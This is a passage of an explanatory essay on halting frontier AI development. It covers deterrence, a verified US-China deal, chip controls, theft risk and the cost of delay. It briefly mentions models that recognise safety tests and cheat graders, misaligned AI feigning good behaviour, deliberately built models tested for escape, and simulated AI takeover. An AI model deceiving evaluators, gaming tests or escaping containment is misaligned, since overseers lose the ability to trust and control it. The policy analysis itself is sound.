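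Inspections would help, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept them. MIRI calls this circular, because a government needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that by most projections fully automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They add that if the process proves too fast, inspections could support an earlier limit.

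#### Where is the red line?

The main red line they suggest is a large fleet of AIs designing the next generation without people. MIRI objects that this line is very close to the danger and that a country can approach it in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. Anthropic's experience supports the objection. METR spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, which is more information than a foreign spy agency would usually have, and still couldn't say whether the company's pace of progress had doubled.

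Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague red lines can still work. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. That is a fair point about deterrence in general, but AI research could become fully automated without any event as obvious as a blackout.

#### Would the threat deter anyone?

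Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a different problem in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. A country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Suppose superintelligence is worth 10 to a government and the project costs 1. If sabotage works 80 percent of the time, racing still has an expected value of 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1. Sabotage would have to work more than 90 percent of the time to make racing a net loss. Otherwise, to deter racing, the other side has to threaten something beyond the project, which is more dangerous.

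Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a determined rival, because the rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. But such protection could make matters worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence has promise because it slows both sides, but warns that if projects became resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, missiles would be the only option left for stopping them.

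#### What if someone miscalculates?

Rehman and colleagues also fear that a government with poor intelligence would attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that any race to superintelligence creates this danger, and that agreed steps and constant communication reduce it. They're right that an unmanaged race would be worse, but deterrence still depends much more on what spies believe than a verified halt does. Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a route to verified agreements, which is plausible even if it wouldn't stay stable for decades.

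Some researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, would rather reduce countries' reasons to attack each other. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr favours mutual restraint and resilience over threats of preventive war. A country that expects to survive a rival's success has less reason to strike first. This eases the fear of domination by a rival, but resilience is much less useful against an AI that nobody controls.

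### A coalition of former rivals

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that deterrence can't be enough, because some powerful people will believe they can win the race whatever the risks. Countries that want to survive would have to make it impossible for anyone to build superintelligence by unsafe methods. MIRI compares this to a wartime alliance of rivals against a common threat.

There are many precedents for rivals fighting a common enemy. Britain and France fought Russia together in the Crimean War, 39 years after the end of the Napoleonic Wars. China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan. The US and Iran both fought the Islamic State in Iraq. Such alliances can also bear enormous costs. At its peak, the Second World War cost the US more than 40 percent of its yearly output, and MIRI expects a halt to AI development to cost far less.

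The comparison is good evidence that deep mistrust between Washington and Beijing doesn't rule out cooperation. But in most of these cases the enemy had already invaded another country, so the threat was plain to everyone. MIRI concedes that the threat from superintelligence is less clear and isn't external in the same way. Members of an AI coalition might also be tempted to build the superintelligence they had united against.

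### What the US government did in June 2026

Governments have already shown that they can withdraw a frontier model quickly. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the US, including Anthropic employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening.

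The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026) reports that the letter cited possible use by military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia.

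The legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, the Commerce Department used its power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and told Anthropic it needed a licence before sharing the models with any foreign national. A note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. S&P Global (2026) reported that a Commerce official later told Congress that other agencies hadn't reviewed the decision and didn't need to.

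Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1. It had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* says Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved US organisations. The Atlantic Council wants Congress to require written evidence for such orders and make them expire after 30 days unless the government renews them with new evidence.

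The order stopped release, which is much easier to enforce than a stop to development. The government could name two products, and anyone with an account could see whether they were still available. Development happens inside the company, and inspectors would have to tell it apart from safety research and ordinary use. The order also didn't prohibit Anthropic's American staff from training the next model.

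Export law is also poorly suited to regulating AI development, because it controls what reaches foreigners. Hoefer (2026) notes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that even a continuously available online model fits it awkwardly. Just Security argues that the administration couldn't lawfully create a general licensing system without an existing statutory power or a new law from Congress.

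A similar order also would not work on a model whose weights are public. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish it.

### Theft during a halt

A developer that pauses AI development still has a model worth stealing. Theft would let an outsider skip training, the stage that chip controls are best at preventing. The thief could then improve the model or use it for research while everyone else remained paused.

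Longer halts give thieves more time to steal AI models. If five companies each have a 5 percent chance per year of having their best model stolen, the chance of at least one theft is 23 percent in the first year and 64 percent over four years. If better security cut each company's yearly chance to 1 percent, the four-year figure would fall to 18 percent.

What little outsiders know about current security isn't reassuring. In 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja called security at most AI companies "remarkably lax" and thought well-resourced countries could access their information. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote that a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. In November 2026 Christiano still considered security at the leading companies weak. Anthropic's recent security work fixed 18,000 vulnerabilities, which is real progress but also shows how many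 there were.

Hoefer mentions a report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The report rests on a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the matter. A group can have access to a model without having its weights, though access alone may be enough for distillation.

A halt makes good security easier. During a race, security work takes engineers away from improving the next model, and strict rules slow researchers down. Once all the companies have stopped, they lose much less by keeping fewer copies of the weights, limiting who can access them and disconnecting the computers that hold them.

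Barnett and Scher observe that deterrence by sabotage needs security strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to spy on and disrupt each project. Probably no company could achieve that level deliberately. Under a verified halt, inspectors could enter openly, so companies could protect their models against everyone else.

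## Keeping the halt in place and deciding when to end it

How long a halt has to last depends on what people want to do with it. Installing equipment to monitor chips might take months. Solving alignment with the help of expert-level AI might take a decade, and raising a generation of smarter people to solve it would take several decades. A longer halt allows more of this work, but it also gives the agreement behind it more time to break down.

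*AI 2040* is the most detailed public attempt to balance these two concerns. In its scenario, a verified deal between the US and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project recommends this plan, which it calls Plan A, but estimates only a 5 to 20 percent chance that anything like it will happen.

The name "Plan A" can cause confusion. In the dispute over whether companies should stop alone, Scott Alexander uses it for any coordinated global pause, including Plan S, the much longer shutdown that the AI Futures Project treats as a rival to its own plan.

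### What Plan A allows at each stage

| Stage | What may continue | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2029, for about six months | Use of existing models | All new training runs |
| 2030 to the mid-2030s | New models below a ceiling that both countries raise together, and new data centres | Rapid self-improvement by AI |
| Mid-2030s to about 2040 | Mass use of AI at the level of top experts | Anything more capable |
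| From about 2040 | Superintelligence, if people are very confident that it is aligned | Superintelligence, if they aren't |

During the first pause, each country would declare its chips. *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) reports that inspectors are expected to find 98.5 percent of all chips. The chips would then go to licensed data centres that the other country's auditors could enter.

When training resumes, companies have to publish their training methods but keep their models' weights and their customers' conversations private. Outsiders can then look for dangerous practices and hidden biases. Publication also makes it less profitable to invent better methods, because rivals can copy them at once. Most progress therefore comes from adding chips, which governments can count. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo argues that this is the safer way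 to advance, because a larger model of a familiar kind is only slightly riskier than the last one, while a new design might break the methods that kept earlier models under control.

The second pause depends on containment. Data centres would have connections so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades, and guards would search staff for storage devices. Researchers would also build misaligned models on purpose, under tight security, to test whether the models could escape. If alignment were still unsolved in 2040, the pause could continue indefinitely.

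Life under Plan A would still change quickly despite the halt. In the scenario, the economy grows by about 85 percent in one year in the early 2030s. By 2036 or 2037, only 8 percent of Americans still do paid work, and everyone receives a share of the proceeds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, finds these forecasts too optimistic but not crazy, and thinks the plan would still work if the economic effects were much smaller.

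Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about the order. He now wants the US to regulate its own companies first and then ask China to match it. China would be more likely to believe an American government that had already accepted some of the burden, and the slowdown wouldn't have to wait for a treaty.

### Why the authors would slow down instead of stopping

The main reason is that they expect the treaty to fail eventually. Alexander points to the START treaties on nuclear weapons, which lasted a few decades and expired in 2026, and to the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. One of Plan A's authors estimates a 35 to 40 percent chance that the treaty will collapse or become largely ineffective within five years. If that rate stayed constant, the treaty would have about a 39 percent chance of lasting ten years and a 6 percent chance of lasting 30.

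Assuming a constant risk of collapse each year may be too pessimistic, because an agreement that survives its first few years may become harder to break. The Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have both lasted more than half a century. But neither required the strongest countries to give up anything as valuable as AI.

The second reason is hidden projects. Suppose a government conceals the 1.5 percent of chips that inspectors can't find. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* estimates that a tenfold cut in computing makes AI's self-improvement six times slower, with a likely range of 3.5 to 8. Progress that would take a year with all the chips would take about 26 years with 1.5 percent of them, or between 10 and 44 years across that range. The open projects could stay ahead of a hidden one under Plan A because they would keep advancing,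 but the hidden project would eventually overtake them under a complete stop.

There are also reasons to end a halt eventually even if nobody cheats. Limits on computing become less effective as AI methods improve, and pandemics and nuclear war remain possible during a halt. Alexander concludes that a delay should last decades at most, because at some point the other dangers outweigh the remaining risk from AI.

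### Plan S and what extra decades would be for

Plan S would last at least a few years, but its supporters disagree about what should end it. The AI Futures Project lists progress in alignment, reliable lie detectors, uploads (simulations of human brains) and enhanced human intelligence as possible conditions. Its preferred version would resume AI development after three to five years and then advance much more slowly than Plan A. The two plans therefore differ mainly in whether people spend the early years with AI at its present level or with AI approaching the level of top experts.

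Plan S is much simpler to run because officials would refuse every new frontier model until there was very strong agreement that training one was safe. Under Plan A, they would have to judge one model after another while companies and foreign governments pressed for approval. Kokotajlo himself thinks that if Plan A fails, it will most likely be because regulators approve a dangerous AI by mistake, probably in the early years when they have the least experience.

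Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, doubts that the research in Plan A would succeed. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he says he expects people working with AI on alignment to settle on wrong answers, and to continue even if the honest answer is to back off. He still sees some hope in the plan, because it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S.

MIRI's leaders would use a long halt to make people smarter. Bostrom writes that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to guide the eventual move to superintelligence. Advocates of this approach expect gene editing or selection of embryos to raise intelligence by at least two standard deviations, or 30 IQ points, in the first generation. Enhancing adults looks much harder because many of the relevant changes happen while the brain is growing.

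Even if a safe procedure for enhancing embryos were ready in ten years, the children would need about 25 more to become researchers. A treaty with a 37.5 percent chance of failing every five years has less than a 4 percent chance of lasting those 35 years. Reducing the chance of failure to 5 percent every five years raises the chance of lasting that long to 70 percent. Anyone who wants to wait for enhanced humans therefore has to expect a far more durable treaty than Plan A assumes.

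It's also unclear whether smarter people would be more careful. Sceptics point out that AI companies already employ many clever people, who are using their talents to build the technology faster. Supporters reply that if people were smarter, more of them would see the danger, and they would find options that nobody can think of today. Neither side has much evidence. Plan S also has less exotic uses, such as testing lie detectors that would help rivals trust one another, or waiting for relations between the great powers to improve.

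If either treaty collapsed after three years, researchers under Plan A would have learned more, because they would have had better AI to study and to use in their research. But the next race would start from more capable AI, with far more chips.

### When a failed halt is worse than none

A halt can make later progress more abrupt if chips and ideas accumulate during it. Suppose that every year the number of chips doubles and better methods triple the effective computing from each chip, but nobody may use either to train a stronger model. If the halt ends after three years, developers can immediately train with 216 times as much effective computing as before (2³ × 3³). Without the halt, they would have gained a factor of six each year, with time to test the models in between. If the halt had also frozen the number of chips and limited research gains to a factor of 1.3 a year, the jump would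 be only a factor of 2.2 (1.3³).

Plan A would allow a much larger build-up. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson calculates that the world's AI computing would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If each tenfold increase in computing makes AI self-improvement five times faster, a process that would have taken a year before the deal would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

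The last figure is hard to believe, since some experiments take days no matter how many chips a developer has. Even if such delays stretched the period to a month, people would have little time to notice a problem and respond. Developers could also start using every method that regulators had banned, because those methods would already be published.

Davidson adds that the harm from a failed halt depends on what would have happened without one. If an uncontrolled race were already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, a faster one could hardly be worse. But if a shortage of chips was keeping progress slow and the risk at 10 percent, a failed halt could cause the explosion people feared.

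Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30 percent with no halt, 10 percent if a halt lasts until alignment is solved, and 45 percent if it collapses into a faster race. The halt is then worth trying only if it has at least a 43 percent chance of lasting. If governments prevented the build-up that makes the race faster, so that a collapse left the risk at 30 percent, the halt would be worth trying with any chance of lasting.

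The AI Futures Project has run about ten role-playing exercises that begin with the US and China already interested in such a deal. On average, they went better than exercises that began with a race. But in about two of them, governments severely limited computing without making research open. Few people could work with advanced AI, so alignment research made little progress over several years. A new administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over. The players already worry about AI, so the exercises are weak evidence of how likely this outcome is, but they illustrate how a halt can last for years without making the eventual restart safer.

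### Destroying the chips, or never building them

Plan A is designed to make the build-up reversible. The US would put its new data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, where the rival could easily reach them. The chips would also need regular permission from the rival to keep running. If the deal collapsed, each side would destroy the other's new computing power, and the race would restart with roughly the number of chips that existed before the deal.

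Davidson doubts that this would work. Inspectors might need days to detect cheating, and by then the cheater could have copied its new models elsewhere. The victim would also have to choose to destroy the cheater's data centres, and it might be deterred by fear of retaliation, the same fear that keeps both sides from using nuclear weapons.

Retaliation would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the cheater could quickly rebuild. By the mid-2030s, that might mean destroying most of both countries' economies. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI carry out the destruction without human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could ruin both countries.

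The alternative is to restrict the supply of chips and let methods improve slowly. This would also slow research, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. One supporter thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years by itself in many cases. The AI Futures Project's estimate makes that plausible. With a tenth of the chips, three years of AI-driven progress would take about 18 years, or between 10 and 24 across the likely range.

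Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable variant but sees several drawbacks. People can't uninvent a method the way they can destroy a data centre. Better methods also leak to hidden projects more easily than chips do. Some safety techniques may need much more computing, such as keeping a model's reasoning in plain words when a more efficient model would reason in a form people can't read. If safety made AI ten times more expensive to run, a country that was adding chips could have enough to cover the increase within a year or two.

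A more drastic version would dismantle existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines those factories use. Its supporters expect rebuilding to take 10 to 20 years, so the world would have time to negotiate again if the treaty collapsed. The initial economic shock would be larger, though, and a hidden project with 100,000 chips would be far more valuable to a country whose rivals had none.

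Davidson's strongest argument for restricting chips is that governments can lift the restriction later. If they find that they can detect cheating and destroy data centres quickly, they can start building more. If they build first and learn that they can't, they will have to persuade companies to scrap trillions of dollars' worth of equipment. That is a good reason to limit chips tightly, at least until someone has shown that the system for destroying them works.

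### Belrose's case that a pause backfires

The AI researcher Nora Belrose made an early version of the argument about build-up in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). She expected a pause to do harm in three ways. Alignment researchers would have to test their ideas on models no better than GPT-4, without feedback from stronger ones. AI capabilities could jump suddenly once the pause ended. During the pause, development would go underground or move to countries with looser rules. She added that a government strong enough to enforce a worldwide ban might become a permanent tyranny.

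Her point about feedback is weaker now than it was in 2023, because researchers have plenty to study in models that hack companies, recognise safety tests and cheat their graders. Plan A would give them better models to study. Her point is still a partial argument against Plan S, because a method that works on today's models may fail on their successors.

Her warning about a sudden jump is correct for a halt that restricts only training, but it is much weaker if the halt also limits chips, because little computing power would then accumulate. Development moving abroad would be a serious problem for a national pause, but a deal between the US and China would cover the countries with nearly all of the chips and the factories that make them.

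To guard against tyranny, Plan A would have no global regulator. Each country would regulate its own companies and could see what the others were doing. Kokotajlo argues that openness and slower progress also make it harder for one president or company to gain an army of AIs that nobody else can match. But the inspections would give governments a great deal of new power, and a longer halt would give them more time to abuse it.

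### What evidence should end a halt

Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* proposes keeping a halt in place until there is "justified confidence" that progress can resume without catastrophic risk. This standard is sensible but vague, which makes it easy to bend when companies are impatient. Before a halt begins, governments would do better to write down the tests for ending it.

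A short halt to set up monitoring can end once inspectors have accounted for nearly all the chips and each side is satisfied that it can prevent theft. In *AI 2040*, this takes until January 2030, and the governments would extend the pause if they weren't satisfied.

Evidence of alignment is much harder to get. Kokotajlo warns that a clever, misaligned AI might behave well until it no longer had to, so a record of good behaviour isn't enough. Planted faults would provide better evidence. One team could train models with hidden aims, and another would try to pick them out without knowing which they were. To show with 95 percent confidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 100, the second team would have to find about 300 in a row. Even then, planted faults may be easier to find than those that arise by accident.

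Researchers should also have to predict how their methods will perform on a larger model before anyone trains it. This would catch methods that don't carry over, as in Anthropic's experiment with Claude agents. If the predictions held for one small increase in capability, governments could allow another, and otherwise the ceiling would stay where it was.

### Who decides, and who has to prove what

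*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A is only half a deal because it has no decision procedures. Under the plan, countries would see one another's research and then bargain, complain and threaten until they agreed on what to allow. Kokotajlo admits this would be messy and hopes it would become more formal over time, but the most important decisions might come before then. MIRI's draft treaty at least names a body that could change the rules, although the US and China would control it.

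Requiring several independent reviewers to agree would make them less likely to approve a dangerous model. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 20 percent chance of wrongly approving one. The model gets through 49 percent of the time if one approval is enough, but less than 1 percent of the time if all three must approve. Requiring unanimity also causes delay. If each reviewer wrongly rejects a safe model 20 percent of the time, 49 percent of safe models are blocked. The benefit is also smaller if the reviewers rely on the same faulty tests, so at least one should come from outside the companies and governments that would profit from resuming.

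Belrose put the burden of proof on those who want a moratorium, since governments don't normally pause new technologies. That is a reasonable rule for starting a halt. Once people have halted development because they accept that the next step could be catastrophic, the burden should shift to those who want to take it. Mistakenly refusing the step loses time and lives but can be corrected, which may not be true of mistakenly approving it.

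The same rule could keep a halt going for no good reason, because officials get blamed more for disasters they allow than for cures they delay, and critics could always ask for one more study. A treaty that expired automatically would solve this, but any country that wanted to race could wait for it to expire. A public review every year would be better. The halt would continue by default, but anyone who voted to keep it would have to name the test that AI had failed.

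### The cost of waiting

About 62 million people die each year, and medicine developed with superintelligence might save many of them. Bostrom asks how long people should accept these deaths to make the launch of superintelligence safer. In his model, everyone alive has a constant yearly chance of dying, which falls sharply after a successful launch. Safety research gradually lowers the risk that the launch kills everyone.

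In a simple version of this model, the risk from launching falls at a steady rate k. People should wait until the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence and m₁ is the rate after it. With Bostrom's life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years, these rates are 2.5 percent and about 0.07 percent, and the best delays are as follows:

| Risk halves every | Delay if the risk starts at 20% | Delay if it starts at 50% |
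|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.1 years | 1.5 years |
| 1 year | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 2 years | 3.2 years | 5.9 years |
| 5 years | 2.2 years | 8.8 years |
| 10 years | None | 9.6 years |

Bostrom also finds that the best delay is usually a single-digit number of years, because people don't need to wait long if safety research is very fast, and waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths in the meantime if it is very slow. For example, if the risk is 20 percent and halves every ten years, one more year of waiting removes about 1.3 percentage points of risk, but the deaths during that year do as much harm as 1.9 points of risk.

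Other assumptions change the answer. Bostrom finds that people who value the near future more should usually wait longer, but should wait less if superintelligence would also make life much better. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to just 60, launching at once would beat never launching only if the risk of killing everyone were below 33 percent. In his main example, that threshold is 97 percent.

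The assumed death rate matters even more for a short halt, since 2.5 percent a year is well above the present rate. At 0.75 percent, a starting risk of 50 percent that halves every five years would justify waiting about 17 years instead of nine. The right wait is somewhere between the two, since people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.

One critic objects that the model treats a 97 percent chance of killing everyone as no worse than killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would reject the second option, so average life expectancy can't be the only thing that matters.

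The harm from waiting also depends on what AI can do in the meantime. Alexander expects Plan A to deliver cures for cancer by 2035 and faster economic growth than most optimists predict, which would make its ten-year delay much less harmful than assumed in the table. The world would give up more under Plan S, though Kokotajlo thinks that if people had 20 years to adopt even today's AI, it would transform the economy about as much as the internet did. A longer halt is therefore easier to justify if people can keep using AI for medicine.
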